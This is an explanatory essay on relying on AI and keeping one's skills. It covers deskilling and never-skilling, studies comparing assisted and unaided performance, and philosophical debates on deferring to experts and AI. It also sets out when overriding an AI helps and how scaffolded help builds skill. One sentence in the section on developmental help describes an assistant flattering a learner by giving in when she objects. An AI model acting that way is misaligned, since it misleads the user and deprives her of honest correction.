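# Depending on AI and staying able to work without it

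## What the question asks: reliance, skill and the removal of AI

People depend on AI when they have handed part of their work or judgement to an AI system for so long that the work would suffer without it. Doctors, programmers, lawyers and students now use AI to read scans, write code, mark up contracts and draft essays. The help often improves the work while it lasts, but its effect on people's own skills is less clear. They may learn from it, stay about as skilled as they were, or lose the ability they would need if the system failed.

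In an invented case, a lawyer reviews supplier contracts for faulty clauses, such as a liability cap with no figure in it or a renewal date that contradicts the notice period. She finds about 70 of every 100 faulty clauses. Her company buys an AI that finds about 90 and needs only minutes, and within a few weeks she runs it first and spends her time on the clauses it flags.

We can ask whether she is right to rely on the AI, whether she is becoming better or worse at reviewing contracts, and whether she could carry on without the AI.

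Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. On the figures given, the reviewer has good reason to rely on the AI because her contracts now go out with fewer faults, and that reason holds even if she reads so little herself that her skill declines. Or suppose she studies every clause that she missed and the AI caught, and becomes a better reviewer. If the company, pleased with the speed, has meanwhile raised her load from six contracts a day to twenty, she still couldn't carry on alone, because fourteen contracts a day would go unread. A reviewer whose skill has declined might cope quite well with an AI outage if two weeks of practice would restore it and her company could wait that long. A reviewer might also rely on the AI unwisely without losing any skill, for example by accepting its output on a rare kind of lease that it handles badly.

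### The terms

An *AI-assisted practice* is a recurring activity, such as contract review, that has its own standards of good work and is now done partly by an AI. *Reliance* means using the AI's output in place of one's own work or judgement on a task, so a reviewer can rely on it for one contract and not for the next. Reliance becomes *dependence* when it is so settled that her work would suffer without the AI. *Deference* concerns her reasons for believing something. She defers when she believes a clause is faulty because the AI flagged it, without having worked through the wording herself.

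Psychologists call handing a mental task to an outside aid *cognitive offloading*. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as physical action that changes the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to make sense of a rotated image or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Their definition does not imply that offloading is harmful.

*Deskilling* is losing a skill through lack of practice. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it, and it threatens trainees more than veterans. Both worries are prominent in medicine. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali and colleagues (2025) describe "upskilling inhibition", which is much the same as never-skilling, in which trainees who always receive the solution may miss the hard cases that build diagnostic judgement. The term "mis-skilled" describes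 trainees who have learned the AI's errors as if they were knowledge. It appears in *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, Medical Brief's news report on *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025).

*Developmental dependence* leaves a person better at an activity than she would have been without the help. Teachers have long aimed for something similar through *scaffolding*, which is help tailored to what a learner cannot yet do, and *fading*, which is the gradual removal of that help as the learner improves. The *ability to leave* means being able to continue the activity without the AI to an acceptable standard, within an acceptable time and at an acceptable cost. It includes *relearning time*, which is how long a person or group needs to regain an acceptable standard of work alone.

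### Practice scores and what people keep

*Assisted performance* is how well a person does with AI available, and *unaided performance* is how well the same person does without it. The distinction is older than current AI. In *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, Salomon (1990) separated effects *with* a computer, which people benefit from while working with it, from effects *of* the computer, which are the lasting changes in people that result from that work.

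Research on learning gives a reason to distinguish learning from performance even when no machine is involved. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent changes that support later retention and use in new settings, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. They review decades of experiments in which learning and performance changed independently, and sometimes in opposite directions.

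In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, people learned to calculate the volumes of four shapes. Some did all the problems for one shape before moving to the next, while others did the problems in mixed order. Those who worked shape by shape got more answers right during practice, but the mixed-order group did better a week later. Shea and Morgan found the same reversal with arm movements. People who drilled one movement pattern at a time were faster in training, but those who practised in random order retained more after ten minutes and after ten days.

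Learning can also occur without showing in performance. Tolman and Honzik let rats wander a maze for ten days without a reward, and they seemed to make little progress. When the rats found food in the goal box on the eleventh day, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had been fed there all along.

Learners are poor judges of their own learning. Soderstrom and Bjork report that people tend to take good performance in practice as a sign of learning, and may therefore prefer methods that teach them less. The problem is worse for the contract reviewer because the AI now does part of her work, so a month with few missed clauses is weak evidence of what she could find by herself.

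Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured how far such scores can mislead. Their 124 participants solved puzzles in which five logical clues determine the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone at the start and the end. In the twenty minutes between, some could give up a few points to have a simulated AI, which was always correct, show them the position of one object. Predictions of the final scores based on speed and accuracy in the middle period were, on average, 0.22 correct objects a minute too high for people who had asked for help and 0.15 too low for people who had not.

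A single test without the AI can also mislead by underestimating a person's skill. Soderstrom and Bjork recount that early learning theorists took slow forgetting and quick relearning as signs that something had been learned well. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork later built a theory on the difference between storage strength (how well a memory is established) and retrieval strength (how easily it comes to mind at the moment). A reviewer who does badly on her first morning without the AI may have lost only easy access to a skill, which a few days' work would restore. Measuring how long she takes to relearn it would reveal this.

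### A missing tool and a changed person

Suppose the AI goes down after a year, and the share of faulty clauses the reviewer finds drops from 92 per cent to 72. That drop alone does not show that using the AI has damaged the reviewer's skill. A colleague who had used the AI for a single day would see about the same drop, from 90 per cent to 70. One day would hardly have changed her skill, so her results would fall because she had lost a good tool.

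Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, set out the distinction formally. One quantity is the gap between a person's score with the AI and her score on a matching task without it. It measures how much of the assisted result she could produce herself today. The effect of having used the AI is a different quantity, which they write as

Φ(X₀, Γ) − Φ(X₀, Γᶜ)

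X₀ is the person's starting state, including her competence, habits of reliance and biases. Γ is the path she took, meaning the whole sequence of her dealings with the AI, and Γᶜ is another path she could have taken. Φ gives her state at the end of a path. The formula subtracts the state she would have reached on Γᶜ from the state she reached on Γ. It does not include her score with the AI.

The comparison is with another path the reviewer could have taken, even though her own past is much easier to measure, because people also change without AI. They improve with practice and feedback, and they tire and forget. The invented scores below show the reviewer in four versions of the same year. In each, she starts by finding 70 of 100 faulty clauses by herself.

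| How she spends the year | Year's end, with the AI | Year's end, without it | Drop when the AI goes | Change from her own start | Difference from a year without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | – | 78 | – | +8 | 0 |
| Accepts the AI's list | 92 | 72 | 20 | +2 | −6 |
| Reads first, then adds what the AI found | 98 | 78 | 20 | +8 | 0 |
| Reads first, then studies what she missed | 98 | 84 | 14 | +14 | +6 |

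Two of these years end in the same 20-point drop, but only one leaves the reviewer worse than she would have been without AI, by six points. The reviewer who accepts the AI's list scores slightly higher in December than she did in January, so an employer who compared the two scores would conclude that the AI had done no harm.

Something close to that happened in the puzzle study. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned people to work without AI, with costly help or with cheap help. All three groups improved on their first scores, by 1.95 correct objects a minute without AI, 1.66 with costly help and 1.32 with cheap help. The cheap-help group improved less than the group without AI, but the difference passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, p < 0.10) and may be chance. In the final round the three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds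 a puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had worked without AI.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 people who could consult an AI during one endgame of the board game Othello with 100 who could not. Players with the AI finished with an average of 27.26 of the 64 discs, against 21.52 for those without it. On two later boards, where nobody had help, the lead of nearly six discs shrank to a quarter of a disc (95% confidence interval −0.58 to +1.09). Having had the AI therefore made no detectable difference to how well people played without it. This does not prove the groups equal, and the study covered only one short session, but the interval leaves little room for a large average loss. Within the AI group, players who scored higher with the AI tended to score somewhat lower afterwards (a rank correlation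 of −0.31), so choosing the strongest solo players by their assisted results would have tended to pick the wrong people.

The other path can also include AI. A company deciding whether to buy the system should compare a year with it to a year without it. A company that already has the system and wants to know how reviewers should use it should compare accepting the list with reading first. In the invented scores, unaided skill is six points higher with reading first. Nobody can live the same year twice, so researchers compare the averages of similar groups, and random assignment gives the cleanest comparison.

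A single score may also be too coarse. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which medical students trained with an AI that was right on most cases but consistently wrong on one kind. When they later worked alone, these students got 26 per cent of cases of that kind wrong, compared with 1 per cent for students who had trained without AI. They did very slightly better than the comparison group on the other cases. The students trained with AI were mis-skilled, and an average over all cases would have hidden much of this.

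### Skills and basic mental abilities

People often worry that AI will make them worse at thinking altogether, not just at tasks like contract review. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) divide that worry into one about skills and one about basic cognitive abilities. Skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, are learned behaviours, backed by relevant knowledge, that people use to do a task well. Basic cognitive abilities are the general capacities that skills depend on, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention.

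The evidence of harm that Cash and colleagues cite concerns skills. Their examples include a school mathematics trial in which pupils who had practised with an answer-giving AI did worse on a later test, though Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed this result and found it statistically uncertain. They also include a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection of growths without AI fell after AI was introduced. Cash and colleagues think basic abilities may hold up better, mainly because they are hard to change. Years of research on "brain training" found that people improve at the trained task but hardly at all in general.

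That argument is indirect. Disuse might still weaken a capacity that training cannot improve, and Cash and colleagues note that schooling seems to shift basic abilities modestly, which leaves open what decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, would do. A World Economic Forum article (2021), written before the chatbots now in question, asserted that earlier digital technology had reduced the need for certain mental functions but not the ability to perform them. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers more than 500 studies and reports early signs that generative AI may erode higher-order thinking and people's monitoring of their own thinking. However, it calls the erosion hypothesised and collects negative findings by design. For now, the case for concern rests on the particular skills people stop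 exercising, and the reviewer has reason to worry about her ability to spot a bad indemnity clause but much less about her memory.

Philosophical argument can clarify when reliance is reasonable and what would count as being able to stop using AI. Mathematical models can show what follows from stated assumptions about how fast people gain and lose skills. Randomised trials compare people who use AI with similar people who don't, usually over short periods. Workplace studies follow practitioners through months of real work, but their comparisons are less reliable. Older automation provides decades of evidence about people who had to take over from machines, though those machines did narrower work than current AI.

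## Philosophical arguments: when deferring to a better judge is rational

Philosophers wrote about deference long before people could defer to AI, usually using the example of a layperson who takes the word of a doctor or scientist without being able to check it. A contract reviewer who accepts an AI's list of faulty clauses does something similar, so if the layperson's deference can be rational, perhaps hers can be too.

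### Hardwig's argument for relying on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts from the many things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. His argument that such beliefs can be rational goes roughly as follows, where A is the expert and B is the layperson.

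1. A has good reasons to believe a claim, because A has carried out the inquiry that supports it.
2. B has not carried out that inquiry. B may lack the training to do so or to judge A's evidence, and may not even understand it.
3. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has done the inquiry and so has good reasons for the claim.
4. Anyone who has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for a claim has good reasons to believe the claim.
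5. Where long and systematic inquiry helps to settle a question, A's view is less likely to be mistaken than any view B could form alone.
6. So B should normally accept A's view instead of making up his own mind.

The argument depends heavily on step 4. Hardwig defends it by arguing that if we reject it, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, thinks the step needs less defending, at least when it concerns knowledge. If B knows that A knows something, B can infer that it is true, since nobody can know a falsehood, and so B knows it too. Whether the step also holds for good reasons depends on what counts as a good reason, though Kappel expects it to hold on many plausible accounts.

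Kappel finds step 3 more difficult, because people who rely on specialists often simply trust them, with little evidence that they did their part properly. He proposes that trust can justify a belief if people are discriminating about which sources they trust and stop trusting them when signs of error appear.

Hardwig also denied that B's reasons are evidence for the claim itself. Worsnip reports in *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the debate, that later philosophers have mostly dropped this point, since a reliable person's word is a legitimate kind of evidence. The rest of Hardwig's argument does not depend on it.

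Hardwig considers the objection that a responsible person would learn enough to check the expert. He grants that a layperson with enough talent might stop depending on any particular expert, but says that one who tried to do without all experts would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Asking a second doctor about the first means relying on another expert. A layperson can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are good ones. The main exception is that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer if the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. When experts are divided, Hardwig thinks the layperson should suspend judgement if possible.

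Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors could not have explained how the team reached a given number in the paper, and no single person could have done the experiment.

However, the contract reviewer does not fit step 2. She is trained, understands the clauses, and finds about 70 of every 100 faulty ones by herself. Hardwig's argument gives her a reason to rely on an AI that does better, but it doesn't cover what she should do with her own opinion when that opinion has some value.

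### Should an authority's view replace one's own reasons?

Linda Zagzebski argues that a person should set her own opinion aside and treat an authority's belief as a reason that replaces her other reasons on the matter, rather than adding to them (Jäger, 2022, *Epistemic Authority*). Philosophers call this *preemption*. The person need not forget her own reasons, but her belief should no longer rest on them. Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority.

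The main argument for preemption is that if the authority is right more often than I am, I can match its accuracy only by following it every time. Whenever I let my own view prevail, I risk replacing a better judgement with a worse one. Worsnip adds that an ideal reasoner might give her own assessment a small weight beside the expert's, but real people tend to overrate their own judgement, so they may do better by giving it no weight.

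Critics reply that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly one route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly another at 5,500 feet, gave no reason and set off, and Bocheński followed. The instructor knew the route by heart, but nothing in the story suggests that he had considered the trainee's calculations. A reviewer can be in Bocheński's position if the client told her on the phone about a side agreement that isn't in the contract.

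Constantin and Grundmann defend preemption by limiting the authority's domain. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible, and a layperson looks up on a clear night and sees nothing. On their view, the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain, because the layperson now has a method at least as good as the astronomer's. Jäger objects that the layperson has the same method on a night when the comet does appear, so the astronomer would lose authority even when the prediction was correct. Their defence also depends on people being able to recognise when their own method is good enough.

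Jennifer Lackey objects that people raised among white supremacists or terrorists may sincerely judge their community's leaders to be the best guides to the truth. If they then replace all their own reasons with the leaders' views, they have no reasons left for correcting those views. Jäger replies that this objection works only against accounts that define an authority as whoever a person believes to be better placed to judge. If an authority must actually be better placed, these leaders were never authorities. He admits that this definition doesn't help people trapped in such a community recognize that their leaders aren't authorities.

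Lackey also raises the problem of absurd testimony. Zagzebski agrees that a patient should stop treating a doctor as an authority if the doctor prescribes 4,000 pills a day. But to see that the advice is absurd, the patient must have kept some ability to judge for herself.

Jäger's own main objection is about understanding, by which he means a grasp of how the parts of a subject connect and how much each reason weighs. Good teachers want pupils to see which of their reasons were sound and where the others went wrong, rather than discard them all and copy the answer. This objection does not refute the track-record argument as an argument about getting true beliefs. The reviewer who wants as many correct verdicts as possible by Friday may do best to copy the AI's list, yet learn almost nothing about contracts.

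### When overriding the AI helps

For questions with two possible answers, such as whether a clause is faulty, simple arithmetic shows when a person's own reasons should change the verdict. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. The reviewer overrides a share *h* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. With only two answers, overriding a wrong one always corrects it and overriding a right one always spoils it. Her final accuracy is therefore

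a + (1 − a)h − af

Overriding helps only if (1 − a)h is greater than af, which means

h/f > a/(1 − a)

When the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. When the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to do so.

Suppose she overrides 60 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and 2 per cent of its right ones, a ratio of 30. The table shows the results for 1,000 clauses.

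| AI's accuracy | Ratio she needs | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 60 | 18 | 94.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 30 | 19 | 96.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 6 | about 20 | 97.6% |

Her skill is the same in every row. She improves on the first two systems' results but makes the third's worse, because it makes few errors for her to correct and she wrongly overrides some of its many right answers. Even a reviewer who caught every error would worsen the results of a system that is right 99 per cent of the time if she also overrode more than about one in 99 of its right answers.

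Being good at the job does not guarantee a high ratio. Suppose a reviewer is right about 80 per cent of clauses, whether or not the AI is right about them, and always follows her own view. She overrides 80 per cent of the AI's errors and 20 per cent of its right answers, which gives a ratio of 4. This is a numerical example of the track-record argument, since always following her own view improves the results only if she is more accurate than the AI.

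The ratio h/f also measures the strength of her reasons for overriding the AI, because it is how many times more likely those reasons are to arise when the AI is wrong than when it is right. A vague feeling that a clause reads oddly may be twice as likely when the AI is wrong, far below the 19 she needs. A blank where the liability cap should have a figure is reason enough to override the AI almost however accurate it is. So the critics of preemption are right that she should keep weighing her own reasons, but as the AI improves, fewer of them should change her verdict.

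The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. If the reviewer is rechecking clauses that the AI has passed as sound, however, a needless query may waste ten minutes, while a missed fault may lead to a lawsuit. The required ratio then has to be multiplied by the harm from a needless query divided by the harm from a missed fault. If the AI's "sound" verdicts are right 95 per cent of the time and a missed fault is 19 times as harmful as a needless query, the required ratio is 1 instead of 19, and any query that does better than chance is worth making.

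An average accuracy can also hide large differences between tasks. Suppose the 95 per cent AI is right on 99 per cent of 900 ordinary clauses but on only 59 per cent of 100 clauses from a rare kind of lease. On the ordinary clauses the reviewer needs a ratio of 99 and should mostly accept the AI's verdicts. On the leases she needs only about 1.4, and the reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time should follow her own view. Doing so raises the total from 950 correct verdicts to 971. But she has to know that the AI is weak on these leases. The medical students whose training AI was consistently wrong on one kind of case did not know about its weakness, and they learned to make the same error.

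AI already outperforms experts in some narrow fields. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) reports that AI systems can read some medical scans more accurately than doctors, and cites the 2024 AI Index Report for AI surpassing human experts at image classification and some diagnostic tasks. Those comparisons are at least two years old, and Lange also cites a critical review of such claims. Where those claims hold, a doctor who freely overrides the AI will probably make diagnoses less accurate. But the results are averages over the images tested, and a doctor needs to know about the patient in front of her.

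### Can an AI be an authority?

Some philosophers doubt that the word "authority" fits an AI. The usual definitions involve someone who has beliefs and intends to pass them on, and most philosophers do not think current AI systems have beliefs or intentions. Bell (2026) recounts in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that Rico Hauswald proposes an analysis of authority that can include AI systems as well as people. Hauswald notes that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or give no testimony. Bell prefers to keep the old concepts and treat an AI as if it were a human witness, but only as a model for working out when to rely on it.

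Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that an AI cannot be an expert because it lacks the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They also argue that a person who has properly made an AI system part of her own way of working can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. The Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice about the paper adds that an AI alone can have weak authority in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think the argument over expertise misses the point of comparing AI with experts, which is to show that an AI can be a source of authority and trust. They say it can be both that and a scientific instrument.

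The label makes little difference to the reviewer. People are right to leave a building when a smoke alarm sounds, even though the alarm has no understanding of fire. But the hybrid view matters in practice, because if authority belongs to the reviewer and the AI together, a reviewer who only forwards the AI's list has not earned that authority.

Lange accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but argues that preemption is riskier with them than with people. When a doctor gives no explanation, a colleague can often reconstruct one from their shared training. Many AI systems, however, give answers that nobody can trace back to reasons, so a user who drops her own reasons is left with none. Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn the user. Both points fit an image classifier better than a current chatbot, which readily offers reasons and expresses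 doubt. But a chatbot's reasons may not match how it reached its answer, so they are weaker evidence than they seem.

Deferring to an AI is not irrational just because its reasoning is opaque. Hardwig's layperson can't follow the expert's reasoning either, and Lange cites Durán and Jongsma's view that trust in AI depends on how reliable its outputs are and does not necessarily require transparency. But opacity does remove one way to notice when a usually reliable AI gets a particular answer wrong.

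In place of preemption, Lange proposes that an AI's output should join the user's other reasons. In practice the user defers by default to an AI with an established advantage, and withholds or reconsiders deference when any of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
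- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemption than it first appears. A reviewer who knows about a side agreement meets the last condition, but merely reading a clause differently is not enough, because the AI's reading is based on the same words. Lange's user and Zagzebski's would therefore reach the same verdict on most clauses. But Lange's user must stay alert for exceptions, and Lange concedes that few current systems easily meet the standards that would make even default deference reasonable.

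Answerability is a separate worry. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility for what they produce. The title of Hauswald's reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective (2026) is a question about why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". That is a fair question if the issue is accuracy, since a source can be reliable without being able to answer for its errors. But answerability is part of why people trust human experts. A lawyer who gives careless advice can lose her clients or her licence, which gives her a reason to be careful and gives clients some assurance that she is. An AI has no licence to lose, and although its developer can be sued or lose customers, the developer also profits when people use the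 system. Hardwig thought that sort of interest could justify a refusal to defer.

### How a novice can pick an expert

All of this assumes that the person can tell who the better judge is. A central problem in Alvin Goldman's 2001 work on expertise is how a novice can choose between rival experts when she can't assess what they say. He suggested looking at how the experts argue, how many others agree with them, what credentials they have, whether their interests might bias them and how often they have been right before. Hauswald poses the same problem for someone choosing between two AI systems.

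Worsnip explains why a track record, which looks like the best of these clues, is hard to use. To know that an expert has usually been right, the novice needs a way to find out the truth without the expert, and if she has one, she needs the expert less. She could instead go by public standing, such as degrees and appointments, which is easy to recognise but does not guarantee reliability. In some subjects, though, she can check a track record herself. Anyone can see whether the comet appears, even though few people could have predicted it. She can check weather forecasts in the same way, but mostly not contract clauses, because a bad indemnity clause may cause no harm for ten years.

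Agreement between sources can also mislead. Goldman pointed out that a second source adds nothing if it merely repeats the first. Lackey replied that human experts seldom merely repeat each other, because they check some of each other's work. Two AI systems that learned from much the same text may share errors even if neither copied the other, so their agreement on a clause could be much weaker evidence than the agreement of two lawyers who read it separately.

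The contract reviewer starts out better placed than Goldman's novice. When her company buys the AI, she can read a few hundred clauses herself, compare her list with the AI's, and examine each disagreement. She doesn't need to be as accurate as the AI to do this, because once it has pointed out a contradiction between two dates, she can see that it is there.

### Whether reliance undermines its own justification

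Her advantage over the novice may not last. She trusts the AI because she has checked it, and checking it takes skill in reading contracts. If relying on the AI wears that skill away, she gradually loses the means to justify relying on it. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2025) raises the related concern that handing reflective work to reliable LLMs could weaken a whole society's standards for justifying beliefs.

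Whether reliance wears the skill away is a question for experiments, and the short studies with puzzles and Othello found no clear loss of accuracy. Even if it does, the reviewer's earlier checks keep some value after she can no longer repeat them. Last year's record is still good evidence this year if the AI, the contracts and the law have all stayed the same.

A reviewer who has lost skill may not notice that the AI has become less accurate. Suppose the AI makes 5 errors in every 100 clauses, and the reviewer rereads 100 clauses each quarter and finds 60 per cent of the errors, or three. A year later her skill has declined, so she finds only 30 per cent, and an update has doubled the AI's errors to 10. She again finds three, so her records show no change although the AI now makes twice as many mistakes. In Kappel's terms, her trust has stopped responding to signs of error, and that responsiveness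 was part of what justified it.

As the reviewer's skill declines, deferring also looks more sensible in each single case. She gets worse at telling the AI's errors from its right answers, so a smaller share of her overrides are correct, and she does better to leave the AI's verdicts alone. Worsnip describes a similar circle among people who defer to experts, in which deferring preserves the inability that made it necessary. The reviewer can therefore have a stronger reason to prefer the AI's judgement to her own while having weaker evidence that the AI is any good.

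She may still be rational to accept today's verdict. Worsnip notes that many philosophers think whether a belief is rational depends only on the evidence for it, not on its long-run effects. On that view, she may be right to accept each verdict but wrong to adopt a working routine that leaves her unable to check any of them. The argument counts against the routine, which she and her employer choose.

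Lange claims that treating the AI's output as one reason among others reduces the loss of expertise, because users must stay active to spot the exceptions. I think this is partly backwards, because a reviewer must already be skilled to notice recurring errors or to see that the AI is poorly suited to a new kind of lease.

Telling her to stay alert does not give her that skill. With an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, she could go through a hundred clauses and see only one error. Lange's rule would protect her expertise only if following it made her read enough contracts closely.

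Defenders of reliance can reasonably reply that most trust was never justified by personal checking. Hardwig's patient could never test his cardiologist himself. Other people do it for him, through examinations, licences and records of results. Similarly, an outside auditor could test the contract AI on clauses whose faults are already known, repeat the test after every update and publish the results by type of contract. The reviewer could then lose much of her skill and still have good grounds for trusting the AI, probably better ones than her quarterly sample of 100 clauses gave her.

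This reply refutes the claim that every user must be able to check the system, but it doesn't settle who should audit the system or what skill they need. When later events reveal the right answer, as with the comet, an auditor mostly needs patience and good records. When they don't, someone has to decide which contract clauses in the test are really faulty, which takes the same expertise that reliance on AI may be weakening. Auditors who learned to read contracts before the AI arrived will eventually retire, and their successors may have had much less practice. If auditors use a similar AI to prepare the test answers, Goldman's point about sources that repeat each other applies to the audit too.

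An audit also covers only the cases in it. A 95 per cent score on standard supplier contracts is weak evidence of performance on an unusual lease, and the reviewer has to notice that the lease is unusual. That takes some skill, though less than finding every fault herself. The auditors need much more skill, but there can be far fewer of them than reviewers. A company or profession that relies on audits has to work out how those few people will get enough practice.

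## Philosophical arguments: when depending on help makes a person more capable

Depending heavily on help can build the ability that people fear AI will take away. The contract reviewer learned her trade from a senior lawyer who, for two years, chose which contracts she saw, read her notes and questioned her about clauses she had passed too quickly. She depended on him more than she now depends on the AI, and by the end she could review contracts without him.

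Alasdair MacIntyre made this kind of dependence central to his moral philosophy in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). He asks how anyone becomes an independent practical reasoner, meaning someone who can judge for herself what she has good reason to do. Such a person can question her present desires, reject reasons that turn out to be bad, and imagine realistically what would happen if she chose differently. Infants can do none of this and learn it only because parents and teachers help them for years.

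A small child mostly acts to please the adults around her. In MacIntyre's account, good teachers have to show her that she will please them by doing what is best, whether it pleases them or not. If they succeed, she has grounds for disagreeing with them. So one sign that help aims at independence is that the learner becomes able to criticise the helper.

MacIntyre thinks even independent adults need friends and colleagues to point out mistakes they cannot see. Asking a colleague about an odd indemnity clause does not make a reviewer less independent, provided she can judge the answer.

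Depending on help can make a person more capable when learning a trade, much as it can when learning how to live. Ferdman (2025) argues in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* that a mentor passes on both the technique and a sense of why the work is worth doing well, which the novice gradually comes to share.

### What makes help developmental

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described two children who, working alone, both solve problems at the level of a typical eight-year-old. With an adult's help, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, but the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. He called the gap between what a child can do alone and with help the *zone of proximal development*. He thought teaching should aim at that zone because what a child does with help today, she can soon do by herself.

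In the invented example, the reviewer showed a similar gap, finding 92 faulty clauses with the AI and 72 without it. Vygotsky would take a wide gap as a sign of promise, while her employer might take it as a sign of dependence. The gap alone supports neither reading, because the answer depends on whether the help leads her to do the work herself.

Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced the idea of scaffolding in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976). In their study, a tutor helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from 21 interlocking wooden blocks. She let each child do as much as possible and stepped in when the child got stuck, for example by simplifying the task, pointing out a feature that mattered or showing how two blocks fitted together. The researchers warned that a tutor who makes the task less frustrating risks making the child too dependent on her. They also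 argued that learners must be able to recognise a solution before they can produce one unaided.

In later work, Wood and his colleagues turned this into a rule of giving more help after a failure and less after a success. An AI could follow the same rule with a trainee reviewer. Suppose she approves a contract in which the renewal date in clause 14 contradicts the notice period in clause 22. The AI first tells her only that she missed a fault. If she can't find it, the AI points her to clause 14, then asks her to compare it with clause 22, and explains the contradiction only if she is still stuck. On the next contract, it starts with a smaller hint if she succeeded and a larger one if she failed.

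This help is developmental because it responds to what she cannot yet do, leaves her the work that builds the skill, and decreases as she improves. An AI that flags every fault before she starts reading does none of these things. If it is taken away after six months, it will not have taught her to manage without it.

It can be hard to tell which part of the work builds the skill. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) proposes that learners need to keep attempting, failing and revising for themselves. On this view, a good assistant supplies the next question or a counterexample, points out an ambiguity without settling it, and lets the learner decide what the problem is. An assistant that takes over the process gives the answer and confidently resolves the ambiguity. It may also flatter the learner by giving in when she objects, which deprives her of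 an argument she could have learned from.

Sweller and Cooper (1985) found in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* that beginners could learn efficiently by studying worked solutions, so the suggestion that finished work teaches little is overstated. A trainee who has never seen a faulty liability cap may need to see several before it makes sense for her to look for one herself. This help should give way to her own attempts fairly soon, because if she only studies solutions, she never finds out whether she can produce one.

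### Which of these an AI can do

An AI tutor can adjust its hints to a learner's answers, and school trials of AI tutors built to give hints instead of solutions have had mixed results. But the tutor may misjudge what the learner can do, as it will if a trainee lawyer pastes in notes that another AI wrote. A senior lawyer could see her ability more directly by sitting beside her and watching her read.

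A general assistant is less likely to withdraw its help. Ferdman observes that assistants are always available and keep offering further help, whereas a good human adviser knows when to stop being the "training wheels". But this results from how companies design assistants, and Ferdman suggests designs that tell users from the start that the aim is to build their abilities, limit the time they spend and guide them to disengage. The technology would allow a contract AI to hide its list until the trainee has submitted hers. The more likely obstacles are that the vendor earns money from use and the employer wants twenty contracts a day.

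MacIntyre's teachers also want their pupils to become independent, and it is doubtful that an AI wants anything. This hardly matters for the clause-14 exercise, because a program can reliably reduce its hints without caring about the trainee. Caring matters more in situations the designers did not foresee. A mentor who wants the trainee to succeed may notice that she has begun to guess or hide her mistakes, and switch to a different method.

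Ferdman goes further and argues that people learn to value a skill through shared, bodily experience with others, which an AI cannot provide. She accepts that people might come to share such values online but thinks this is much harder. Her argument may hold for friendship or moral attention, but it is less convincing for contract review, where a trainee could practice mostly with software and still learn from colleagues why careful work matters.

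### The person with the tool

All of this assumes that the learner should eventually manage without the help. But nobody expects a short-sighted person to give up glasses, and the extended-mind theory gives a reason to treat some thinking tools the same way.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They argue that when something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

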